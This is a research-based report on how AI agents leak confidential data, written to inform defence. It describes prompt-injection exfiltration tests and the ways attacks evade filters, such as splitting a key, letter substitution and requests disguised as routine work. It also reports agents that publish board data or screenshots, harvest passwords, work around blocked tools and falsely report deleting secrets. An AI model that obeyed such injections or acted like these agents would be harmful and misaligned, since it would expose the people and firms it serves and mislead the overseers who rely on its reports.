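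An approved registry is a company's collection of vetted tools, and its agents can use only those. It would have been the simplest defence against postmark-mcp, because asking Postmark about the tool would have exposed the impersonation before anyone at the company installed it. But someone has to maintain the registry and repeat the check for each new version. Red Canary, a security company, observes that companies have adopted MCP servers faster than they have developed ways to vet them.

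A gateway is a program between the agent and its tools that can record or block each tool call. With ContextLeak, the gateway's log would show a whole conversation going into a tool that needed only a sentence. A gateway placed before the postmark-mcp tool would have recorded a normal email. To catch the hidden recipient, the company would have had to compare that record with Postmark's log of what was sent. The gateway's log also holds confidential data and needs protection. The gateway itself can be the weak point, and many companies use one, LiteLLM, for their requests to models.

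Sending each tool only the data it needs works best when ordinary software enforces the limit. A weather tool needs a place and a date, so the software can reject a call that contains 3,000 words of conversation. Jia and colleagues warn that strict checks can break legitimate uses, because tools often need context. This is a problem for translation and email tools, whose arguments can be any text.

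For model providers, the minimum means keeping real credentials out of the context, for example with the placeholders that coding agents can use. A company can also send prompts directly to a provider, so fewer firms can read them. Running a model on the company's own computers removes the outside provider, but the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950. Dragos considers running a model locally worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

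Dragos also recommends that developers plant canary credentials in their own prompts. These are fake credentials that trigger an alert when someone tries to use them. They don't prevent theft, but they may provide the first warning of it, since none of the three breached providers had noticed the intruders.

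## Laboratory tests of whether models and filters stop a leak

Two other research teams used fake secrets as bait in 2026. They put a secret into an agent's context, gave the agent a malicious web page to read, and recorded whether it sent the secret out. Their experiments help show how far a company can rely on a model to refuse the page's instructions, or on a filter to catch the leak if the model doesn't.

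### Silent Egress

In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues tested an agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. ("Egress" means outgoing network traffic.) The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The agent's software fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context, which already contained a fake API key. That material included an instruction to send the key to another address.

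The researchers ran the server at that address and counted an attack as successful if any request from the agent reached it. Most earlier tests judged agents by what they wrote to the user.

The agent contacted the server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those cases the user got a harmless-looking answer, so checking the visible text would have missed about 400 of the 423. A better filter on answers could have stopped EchoLeak, but it would not have worked here because the data left in a tool call before the agent wrote its answer. In another 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, so contact with it is a reliable sign that an attack has worked.

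In half of the 480 runs, the page contained instructions to send the key in four pieces, each in a separate request, because a filter may not recognise a fragment. The agent contacted the server in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when the instructions were to send the whole key at once. The 77% may overstate how much the attacker learned, because a request counted even if it carried none of the key. The first request carried any of the key in only 26% of the split runs.

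Lan and colleagues made the test easy for the attacker by leaving the key in plain view, giving the agent minimal instructions, and using a small model. Like Jia and colleagues, they suspect that more capable models could be more vulnerable, but they didn't test any.

They did test several defences, with 30 runs for each, on the version of the attack that asks for the whole key.

| Defence | Agent tried to contact the attacker | Request got through |
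|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% | 57% |
| Allowlist of domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter on words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter on random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the clearest, because the agent tried to send the key in every trial and the software always blocked it. But the attacker's domain was not on the list, so the test doesn't cover leaks through permitted domains, such as the Claude Cowork leak.

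The zero leaks recorded with the three filters are weaker evidence. The filter on suspicious addresses rejected any address whose path contained the word "collect", which appears in the paper's own examples of attack addresses. The filter on random-looking values had nothing to block, because the agent made no attempts in those runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such values while the filter was on. That is hard to believe, because such a filter examines a request only after the model has written it, so something else probably differed between the runs.

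That last filter is also easy to check by hand. It measures a value's Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the value's characters that are character $i$. A varied string scores high and a repetitive one low. The filter blocks values of more than 10 characters that score above 4. The example key that the paper uses to explain splitting scores about 3.85, so the filter would let it through whole. It would also ignore Maria's bid price, which has only seven digits.

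### The Framing Gap

The agent in Silent Egress obeyed fairly blunt commands, which better models usually ignore. In August, *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested whether those models also ignore the same request when it looks like routine work.

The researchers gave each of six models a fake session token, an instruction never to send it anywhere except one trusted site, and a web page to summarise. The model then chose once between finishing the summary and calling a tool that posts data to an address. The tool only recorded the call, so nothing left the researchers' machine. They ran each attack with a clean page and a poisoned one, and counted it as successful only if the model kept the token private with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

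Ten attacks requested the token more or less openly, and GPT-4o leaked it in none of 200 trials. Rahman and Kim then rewrote one of these attacks in seven ways. Some versions presented the token as a technical detail that a normal procedure required, and others used a destination whose name resembled the trusted one. Obeying any version would have sent the same token to an outsider. GPT-4o leaked it in all 20 trials of two versions and in 70% of the trials of a third.

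| Model | Openly worded attacks | Reworded attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 27.5% |

The averages in the right-hand column depend heavily on which wordings the researchers chose. One wording worked on GPT-4o every time but never on GPT-4o-mini. When Rahman and Kim paraphrased one of the strongest wordings five times, GPT-4o's leak rate ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work, and three of the five paraphrases picked at random had a 96% chance of including a successful one.

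Inventing a new pretext was much harder. The researchers wrote thirteen, and GPT-4o leaked nothing in 130 trials. But some of the same ideas worked up to 60% of the time when put into the text of an attack that already worked. A single working page is therefore useful to other attackers, who can adapt it without understanding why it works.

Pages that called the token a credential failed, which fits Zenity's experience with Cursor.

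### What the confidentiality instruction contributed

To test whether the rewording made GPT-4o disobey its instruction to protect the token, Rahman and Kim removed the instruction. The openly worded attacks still failed every time. The reworded ones succeeded in 38.1% of trials, compared with 31.9% when the instruction was there. That difference is too small to mean much, because two runs of an identical set-up had differed by more.

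The instruction to protect the token had very little effect. GPT-4o ignored the open requests even without it, and followed the disguised ones because they looked like part of the job. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style can override its label.

A broader instruction worked better. When Rahman and Kim listed the forbidden actions and added that the token must not leave "in any form", GPT-4o leaked it in none of 120 trials. With the list alone, it leaked the token in 39 of 80. A company that worded its instruction slightly differently could not easily predict which result it would get.

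The same attacks failed against the ChatGPT product in all 48 valid trials. With so few trials, their true success rate could still be as high as 7.4%. Rahman and Kim couldn't tell whether a filter, a different model or OpenAI's instructions caused the difference. They also checked only whether the token appeared in ChatGPT's reply, and didn't connect any tools that could have sent it elsewhere.

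### Filters on what comes in and what goes out

GPT-4o-mini was much better at spotting these attacks than at resisting them. As an agent, it leaked the token in 62.5% of the reworded trials. When asked only to decide whether a page contained an instruction to reveal or transmit a secret, it flagged all 80 poisoned pages and none of the clean ones. Rahman and Kim call this an upper bound because they had told the detector exactly what kinds of behaviour to look for. The four detectors in the ContextLeak tests were not told this and missed almost all the attacks.

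Their filter on outgoing data did worse. It blocked any request that contained the token unless the request was going to the trusted site. The researchers then changed the pages to tell the model to disguise the token, for example by spelling it backwards. Across the set of attacks, GPT-4o leaked the token 57% of the time without the filter and 50% with it. The researchers improved the filter to undo those disguises, and the leaks stopped. Then they tried a simple letter substitution that the filter couldn't undo, and the token leaked in every trial.

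Special training didn't solve the problem either. SecAlign, one of the training methods that seemed to help against ContextLeak, still let through 32.5% of the reworded attacks on a version of Llama-3.1-8B. It blocked the standard injection it was designed to stop in all 20 trials, so the researchers had apparently set it up correctly.

An allowlist of destinations stopped every reworded attack, and so did splitting the agent in two so that the part reading the page never held the token. The research design CaMeL takes the second idea further. Rahman and Kim acknowledge that both results follow largely from how the defences work. An allowlist that names only the trusted site will block every other site, including legitimate ones, whatever the model has written. Their agent also made only one decision per trial, so the experiment can't show what happens when a blocked agent looks for another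 way, as Gemini did in Antigravity.

### Results for current models

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and newer models resist injections far better, but their scores still depend on how hard the tester tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Earlier tests using fixed or weak attacks had reported success rates near zero against most of these defences. The adaptive attacks, which came from automated search and a contest with more than 500 people, got past most of the twelve over 90% of the time.

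Anthropic has since published results for adaptive attacks, which at least partly answers that criticism. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reviewed the company's June system card (the safety report that comes with a new model) and gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding tasks, where testers had 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for an earlier model, Opus 4.8, was 2.09%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for indirect injection.

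OpenAI reported on October 7 that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect injection and 99.99% against direct injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the first score is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded. The indirect score isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 0.41%, because it comes from a fixed list of attacks and Anthropic's comes from 200 adaptive attempts.

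The available figure for Google is older and covers both a filter and a model. Nasr and colleagues got past Google's Model Armor filter, with Gemini 2.5 Pro behind it, more than 90% of the time. Their attack program could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker usually can't. We also can't infer from this result how current Gemini models would do.

These models are no longer the latest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

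### Why a good filter still produces mostly false alarms

Suppose that a company's agents make 100,000 outbound calls a day and that 10 of them are thefts. A filter catches 95% of thefts and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate calls. On an average day it produces

$$10 \times 0.95 = 9.5 \ \text{true alarms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 99{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}000 \ \text{false alarms}$$

Only 10 of each day's 100,000 calls are thefts, so even a small error rate on the 99,990 harmless ones means that fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Checking a day's alarms at five minutes each takes 84 hours, and the filter still misses a theft about every two days.

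The company could avoid the checking by having the filter block calls automatically, but then 1% of legitimate calls would fail. If the errors were random, an agent that makes 50 outbound calls during a job would have about a 40% chance of having at least one legitimate call blocked. Developers and office workers who run into this every day will ask for exceptions or for the filter to be switched off.

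For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one legitimate call in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, if a filter makes no mistakes in $n$ harmless cases, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as $3/n$. Showing a rate of 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 harmless calls without a false alarm. A few dozen clean pages are too few to show whether a detector that raises no false alarms on them is excellent or useless at this scale.

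### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. The table also includes the rates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol, each taken as a rate per attempt.

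| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41% (Claude Fable 5, coding) | 4% | 34% | 71% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect injection) | 25% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Three hundred attempts is not many, because an attacker could send one email to each of 300 employees at a company where everyone has an assistant that reads their inbox, and a single leak might be enough.

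These figures are rough because real attempts aren't independent. If a few situations are easy to attack and most are nearly impossible, repetition helps the attacker less than the formula suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula suggests. A security team is also more likely to notice 300 similar emails than one.

A resistant model and a filter together stop more attacks than either does alone. If 1% of attacks get past the model and the filter misses 5% of those, only 0.05% succeed, and 300 attempts have a 14% chance of producing a leak. But these figures hold only if the filter's mistakes are independent of the model's. A request that looks routine to the model may well look routine to the filter too, and Nasr and colleagues' attacks got past models and detectors at the same time. A check on where the data is being sent is less likely to fail along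 with the model, because it doesn't depend on the request's wording.

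## The Cyberhaven experiment: agents that publish secrets without an attacker

A model that resisted every injection could still leak data, because some leaks involve no attacker. In November 2026, the data security company Cyberhaven reported an experiment in which agents doing ordinary marketing work made confidential information public in 87 of 100 runs.

### One report, five models

In a test described in Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), Cyberhaven's researchers built a simulated company and told agents to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents could read relevant internal documents, including confidential board papers and customer data. The researchers had identified the sensitive documents as confidential, and the agents often recognised this. In most runs they published information from those documents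 anyway.

The models were DeepSeek, Kimi K3, Qwen, Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, according to *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. The first three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

| Models | Runs | Runs that disclosed secrets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| Claude and GPT-6.1 | 40 | 30 | 75% |
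| All five | 100 | 87 | 87% |

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but comparing three models with two can't show that closed models are safer in general. A model that leaks in three out of four runs is not safe to use with board papers.

In 16 of the 57 open-weight leaks, entire confidential files became public. In the other 41, the agent published information from the files but not the files themselves. A rule that stops confidential files from leaving the company would have missed all 41.

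Cyberhaven tested one task in one simulated company, and the task gave one agent access to both secrets and a publishing tool. The 87% rate is for that task, and it would be a mistake to apply it to office agents in general, which have different permissions and mostly don't publish anything.

The grading looks fairly sound. Software classified the runs, and people checked 29 of them. They confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29 and agreed with the software's classification in 26, so none of the three disagreements involved a falsely reported leak. If the researchers picked the 29 at random, up to about 10% of the reported leaks could still be false, which would reduce the 87 to about 78 but leave the conclusion much the same.

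The two press accounts differ on what the agents had been told. 商傳媒 reports that the prompts explicitly demanded confidentiality, while Business Quarter mentions only that the documents were identifiable as confidential. Depending on which account is right, the agents either broke a direct instruction or failed to apply a rule that most employees would take for granted. Either is plausible, given that instructing GPT-4o to protect a token had little effect in Rahman and Kim's tests.

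Cyberhaven (2026) also had a commercial interest in an alarming number, because it launched a product called Agentic Data Security on November 5. The company did not include the product in the experiment, so the results are not evidence that it would have helped.

### Why asking the user rarely helped

Agents in the test could ask a simulated user for permission. The researchers programmed this user to tell the agent to use its own judgement.

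The "use your judgement" reply made less difference than one might expect. In 69 of the 87 leaks, the agent never raised the confidential material with the user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied at all. The reply still looks like a serious flaw in the design, because a real manager might well have said no, and an agent told to use its judgement could reasonably think the decision was its own.

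So the agent mentioned the confidential material to the user in only 18 of the leaks, and it may not have waited for an answer in all of those. Even if the user had refused every time, at least 69 of the 100 runs would still have disclosed secrets.

The user replied to the agent before publication in 33 of the leaks. The agent raised the material in at most 18 of those, so in at least 15 the user replied without having been told about the problem. Such a run could look to an auditor like one with human oversight.

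An approval request of this kind works only if the agent notices the problem, describes it accurately, and then waits. Many agents here recognised that the documents were confidential but didn't pass that on.

An agent's description of its own actions can also be wrong. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents' failures, found agents that reported deleting confidential information when the data was still accessible. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. A person who relied on the agent's report would have believed it was. The Antigravity user who approved a "visual debug token" was also misled, but by a request that an attacker had supplied.

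Cyberhaven's simulated user never got tired, so the experiment can't measure approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Simple arithmetic suggests why this happens. Suppose Maria's agent asks her to approve 40 actions a day, and one in 2,000 would leak something. She would see a dangerous request about once every ten working weeks, among roughly 2,000 harmless ones. Reading each request properly for half a minute would take her 20 minutes a day, and most people would stop doing that long before the tenth week.

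Asking for approval more often would therefore be a poor remedy for agents that fail to ask. It would be better to have ordinary software decide when to ask, and only about the few actions that can make something public. The next case shows what those actions might be.

### PixelLeak: screenshots in public view

The company in Cyberhaven's experiment was imaginary, but agents have made similar mistakes at real ones. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on September 29, 2026, describes more than 13,000 internal images that anyone could view on GitHub. They came from developers at over 300 organisations, including one of the world's largest technology companies and a frontier AI lab.

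Each case Glow investigated began with a harmless request. A developer had changed how some software looked and asked a coding agent to prove that the change worked. Reviewers needed before-and-after screenshots. GitHub hosts such images for people who use its website, but coding agents work through typed commands and couldn't use that feature. So they put the images in a public repository (a store for a project's files), where both the reviewers and the public could see them.

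Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, running the model Opus 5, on a private version of Minesweeper. The researchers asked the agent to change the colour of the header and show the result. The agent concluded in its written reasoning that GitHub fetches images anonymously when it displays a review, so a picture stored in the private repository would appear broken. It was also supposed to leave nothing in that repository except the page it had edited. It therefore created a new public repository and put two screenshots there.

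The agent had information that the project was private, but it deliberately chose a public repository so that reviewers could load the images without logging in. It didn't account for who else could see them.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent checking a fix to an internal billing screen published images that included a utility company's billing records. The images were still public when Glow told the manufacturer about them. A financial services firm exposed its internal treasury console, a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two recordings showing the steps for moving money.

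In about a third of the affected organisations, developers were using gitshot, an open-source program that posts images online for code reviewers. In several large companies, the agent had found the program by itself. Unlike postmark-mcp, gitshot had no hidden function. It worked as its maker intended, and the mistake was to use it for confidential images.

At one software vendor, agents began using the workaround to publish screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved it as a skill to apply to every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release, all of which would be valuable to a competitor.

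Several common controls were badly placed to catch this:

- A network allowlist would normally include GitHub, because the developers' own work was there.
- A company can forbid public repositories in its own GitHub organisation, but 93% of the cases involved a repository that an employee had created under a personal username.
- Many scanners that search for leaked secrets read text, and these were pictures.

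The agent at the manufacturer ran on an employee's laptop, so software on that laptop could in principle have detected the upload. Glow stresses this point and has a commercial interest in doing so, since it sells security software for devices. The point is still fair, because the manufacturer's other controls covered places where the images never went.

Glow's count is a minimum, because it includes only the images the researchers found. It also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many screenshots agents shared safely over the same months. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That is enough to show that such accidents are not isolated, but it doesn't give a rate either.

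### Passwords read in search of a missing file

A coding agent can also expose secrets by reading too much. On November 22, 2026, *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected all the variables on the PC instead. Developers often keep passwords in these variables, which are named settings that programs can look up, and the assistant leaked live ones.

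The assistant later reported that it had leaked passwords for production systems and access tokens for human resources software. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions.

When an agent's model runs on another company's servers, any password the agent reads has already been disclosed to that company, and intruders could take it from there, as they took the keys in the Dragos study. A developer who finds that an agent has read a live password should therefore replace the password, even with no sign that the agent sent it anywhere else.

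The repetition is the most worrying part. Udinmwen attributes it to agents' lack of institutional memory, which leads them to ignore past warnings. An agent starts each session with a new context, so a warning from the previous session has no effect unless someone has saved it where the agent will read it. In the PixelLeak case, the software vendor's agents saved the unsafe method between sessions. Glow's advice to review shared skills and instruction files makes sense because one bad line in such a file can affect every later job.

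In both cases the agent hit an obstacle, either a command line that couldn't attach images or a missing file, and looked for a way around it, much as Gemini did when Antigravity blocked its file tool. A company can make this less likely by providing a safe way to do the task. A private image store that works from the command line would have removed the reason for the public repositories. A clear error message telling the agent to stop and ask might have prevented the search for passwords, though a model can ignore a message. The placeholder credentials described earlier are more dependable, because an agent that reads every variable on the machine then finds no real credentials.

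### Approval before something becomes public

Glow recommends placing a check in front of certain actions, so that software either blocks them or holds them until a person approves. Kavichselvan (2026), in *AI Agents Exposed 13,000 Private Developer Screenshots From Hundreds of Companies*, lists four:

- creating a public repository
- uploading to a personal account
- uploading to a gist, GitHub's format for sharing short pieces of text or code
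- switching a repository from private to public

This is a much better design than relying on the agent to ask. The check depends on the action, so it works even if the agent sees nothing wrong. It runs before the action, so the agent can't publish first and get the answer later, as happened in 54 of Cyberhaven's runs. Most developers also rarely take such actions, and a person who sees two requests a month is more likely to read them than one who sees 40 a day.

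The wording of the request still matters. Almost anyone would say yes to "Add screenshots for the reviewers?" If software composed the request from the actual command, the developer could learn from it that the agent was about to create a public repository under their personal account, containing two pictures of the billing screen. Most developers would refuse that, or at least look at the pictures first.

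Glow also advises against blanket automatic approval, which lets an agent act without stopping for permission. Developers turn it on because the interruptions annoy them, so a company that wants it left off has to keep interruptions few.

The four actions are specific to GitHub. An agent with a shell could upload the same pictures to another site, and the check would not cover that upload. To prevent it, the company would also have to limit which sites the agent can reach. Even within GitHub, a check that covers only ordinary uploads might miss images stored in a release, which is a packaged version of a project. Glow warns that a release can contain images while the list of files looks empty.

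Some research organisations go further than Glow and recommend human approval at every point where data leaves the company, according to 商傳媒. That is sensible for an agent that publishes one report a month, but for one that answers customers' emails all day, it would bring back the problem of too many approval requests.

A well-timed check would not have solved the problem in Cyberhaven's test either. The user had asked the agent to publish a report, and the destination was correct, so if software had stopped the agent to request confirmation, the user would have had good reason to approve. To prevent the leak, the user would have had to read the whole report and recognise that a certain figure came from a board paper, which is hard for anyone who hasn't read the board papers. In the PixelLeak cases, nobody had asked for anything to be made public, so the action alone was enough to show that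 something had gone wrong.

### Permission to read and permission to publish

Maria's assistant may open any file that Maria may open, but that permission doesn't limit who may see what the assistant then writes. The missing limit matters less for a human employee, because Maria knows without a written rule that she may use the bid price to plan her week but not put it in a press release.

Business Quarter notes in its discussion of Cyberhaven's results that an agent may need confidential financial records to prepare an internal analysis without needing the right to publish them through an outside application.

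The same problem arises when an agent writes to a single outsider. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes a test of simulated office work in which an agent negotiating a contract renewal disclosed its own side's tactics and budgets. The agent needed that information to negotiate well, and it needed to write to the other company, but it should not have included the information in its messages.

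| Case | What the task required | What it did not require |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberhaven's report | Reading product results and publishing a report | Publishing anything from board papers or customer data |
| Contract renewal | Reading the budget and writing to the other company | Telling the other company the budget |
| PixelLeak | Showing screenshots to the project's reviewers | Creating public repositories |
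| Password leak | Reading one configuration file | Reading every variable on the PC |

The last two are easier to prevent, because the company can remove the unnecessary permission. For PixelLeak, it could give the agent a login that works only for the private repository, so the agent could not create a public one. But a coding agent on a developer's machine often uses the developer's own login, which is how so many of the images ended up in personal accounts.

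Removing a permission doesn't work for the report or the negotiation, because the agent needs permission to both read and send. Better judgement by the model would help, but it isn't yet enough on its own. LeadDev reports violation rates of up to 51% for frontier models in the tests of office work, and concludes that more capable models leak more. Cyberhaven's results strongly support the finding that frontier models leak often, but they hardly support the conclusion about capability, since Claude and GPT-6.1 leaked less often than the open-weight models.

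The problem is hard partly because the right behaviour depends on the situation. A new employee's home address may go to the payroll department but not to the whole team. The Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes considered proper data handling highly contextual, so when they jointly tested agents on everyday tasks, they wrote specific guidelines for some of the tasks. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, the guidelines stated what the agent could and could not share, and the agents had instructions to follow them. Few companies have written down their own expectations in that much detail, so agents often have no written rule to consult.

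A company can avoid much of the problem by using separate agents to publish material and to read confidential files. For a task like the one in Cyberhaven's experiment, an employee could first put the product figures that can be published into a separate folder. The agent that writes and publishes the report would have access only to that folder, so it couldn't reveal what the board had discussed. A second agent could read the board papers for internal analysis but would have no way to publish.

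This approach requires some human work at the start and leaves the agent less well informed. The employee has to decide which figures are fit to publish, but only once, for a handful of documents, and with the originals open. That is far easier than finding a stray confidential number in a finished report.

Some jobs can't be divided this way. The negotiating agent, for example, has to know its budget while it writes to the other side, so the company needs a rule about where each piece of information may go. Sensitivity labels like those in Microsoft Purview can express such a rule, but they are normally attached to files, and in at least 41 of Cyberhaven's runs the secret leaked without its file. To stop those leaks, the restriction would have to follow the information from the board paper, through the model and into the new report.

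## CaMeL and FIDES: tracking confidential data through an agent's work

Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them through every computation and checks them before anything leaves, so a restriction follows the information rather than staying with the file. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and Microsoft adapted it to agents in two designs, CaMeL and FIDES. They assumed that an attacker would sometimes deceive the model, so both designs use ordinary software to stop the data from leaving when that happens.

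### How the labels combine

At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. For a piece of data $x$, $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read it. The trust label $u(x)$ is 0 if $x$ comes only from trusted sources, and 1 if an outsider could have written or altered any part of it. When software produces $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the labels combine as follows:

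$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad u(z) = \max(u(x),\, u(y))$$

When an agent combines data from two sources, only people who may read both sources may read the result, and the result is untrusted if either source is. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context a language model used for an answer, so the answer takes the combined labels of the whole context.

Before the agent sends data $d$ to a set of recipients $P$, the software checks that every recipient may already read it:

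$$P \subseteq R(d)$$

A policy can also require $u(a) = 0$, where $a$ is the agent's decision to send, so that no untrusted text was in the context when the model chose the action. This trust rule stops an attacker from steering the agent at all, whereas the readers rule limits what the attacker can get.

Only Maria and the finance director are allowed to read the email with the bid price. Only Maria and the newsletter's sender are allowed to read the newsletter, which is untrusted. Once both messages are in the model's context, only Maria is allowed to read anything the model writes. Fetching a web address that ends in 2310000 would reveal the price to the site's owner, so the software blocks the request.

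### A forged name in a document

An attacker can also steal data without giving the agent any instruction. Suppose only Maria and the finance director may read some notes on the bid, and Maria tells her assistant to send the notes to the person named in a contact sheet. A supplier can edit the sheet, and someone there has replaced the finance director's name and address with their own. A filter that looks for injected commands finds nothing, because the sheet contains only a name and an address.

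An earlier design would have failed here. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and the privileged model can refer to its answers by name but can't read them. The contact sheet therefore couldn't add an action to the agent's plan. But Maria asked for an email, and the quarantined model supplies the address, so text in the sheet could still change where the email goes. The DeepMind researchers pointed out this gap, as Willison acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), and designed CaMeL to close it.

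### How CaMeL handles the request

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps Willison's two models and adds an interpreter, a program that carries out code step by step. The privileged model sees Maria's request and the list of tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. For this request, it would look roughly like this:

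```
sheet = read_file("contact sheet")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the person's email address", sheet)
notes = read_file("bid notes")
send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

The interpreter then runs the program:

1. It reads the contact sheet and tags the contents with their source and their permitted readers.
2. It gives the sheet to the quarantined model, which returns the forged address. The address inherits the sheet's tags.
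3. It reads the notes and tags them in the same way.
4. Before sending the email, it passes the proposed call and all the tags to a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as short Python functions that answer "allow" or "deny" and give a reason.

The supplier is not a permitted reader of the notes, so the interpreter either blocks the transfer or requires Maria's approval first. The forged address deceived the quarantined model, but this made no difference because the privileged model had finished the program before anyone opened the sheet, and the policy does not depend on a model's judgement.

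The outcome depends on which policy the company has chosen. In Willison's example, an email can go to a trusted address without the user's approval, but any other email needs it. The table compares this policy with the readers rule.

| Person named in the sheet | Recipient must be a permitted reader | Recipient's address must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| The finance director (genuine) | Sends | Asks Maria |
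| The supplier (forged) | Asks Maria | Asks Maria |
| Another permitted reader (forged) | Sends to the wrong person, but nothing leaks | Asks Maria |
| A new consultant who should get the notes (genuine) | Asks Maria | Asks Maria |

The new consultant is the difficult case, because people often send a document so that someone new can read it, and labels can't show whether Maria intends that.

Some of this checking can happen before the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues extended CaMeL to check every path the program could take for forbidden ones, such as a path that sends a message to an address that came from untrusted text. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can rewrite the program before the agent has used any tools. This saves time and money, but the check would flag Maria's request whether or not the name was forged, because the agent has not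 yet read the sheet.

CaMeL also keeps the user's documents from the privileged model's provider, because that model is never given them. The quarantined model's task is easier, so it can be a smaller model, perhaps small enough to run on the user's own computer. If it had run there, the intruders in the Dragos study would have found Maria's request at the model provider, but not her files.

### How FIDES hides and inspects data

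FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns a result, software compares the result's labels with those of the context so far. Anything that would make the context less trusted goes into a variable, a named store that the planning model can mention but not read. The planning model might see an email's date, for instance, with a placeholder where the body would be. It can do three things with the placeholder:

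- pass the hidden text, unread, to another tool
- have a quarantined model answer a question about the text, with the answer going into a new variable
- inspect the text, which brings it into the context and makes every later decision untrusted

CaMeL has no equivalent of inspection. Its program can contain branches, such as booking a hotel only if the rating is above 4, but the privileged model has to write all of them in advance. FIDES can handle jobs where the text determines what to do next, though the agent may then lose permission for some actions.

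FIDES can also limit how much untrusted text gets through. If a user asks the agent to add any meeting request in the latest emails to the calendar, the planning model first needs to know only whether the emails contain one. Software can force the quarantined model to answer yes or no. An attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can't fit an instruction into a single bit, so a policy may let the agent act on the answer. Costa and colleagues did not test this option.

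With the forged contact sheet, the planning model would have the quarantined model extract the address into a variable. The planning model would then call the email tool with that variable and the notes. If the policy requires a trusted address, as the paper suggests for messages, the software blocks the call.

The email policy that Costa and colleagues used in their tests appears to let the forgery through. It allowed a send if every recipient could read the data, or if the decision to send came from a trusted context, and the trust check ignored the labels on the address and the message. Here the decision came from Maria's own request, so the notes would go to the supplier. They would be safer if the planning model had inspected the address, because its context would then be untrusted and the send would be allowed only if every recipient could read the data. The policy is permissive because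 a decision no outsider influenced is probably what the user wanted, but the forged name shows why the policy also has to cover the inputs.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a 2024 benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It pairs these tasks with malicious instructions in the data the agent reads.

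Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o. FIDES allowed 21 with its policy checks switched off and none with them on. The ordinary agent also allowed none once the researchers gave it labels and the same checks. So the checks provided the security, and the hiding was meant to help the agent get more done under them.

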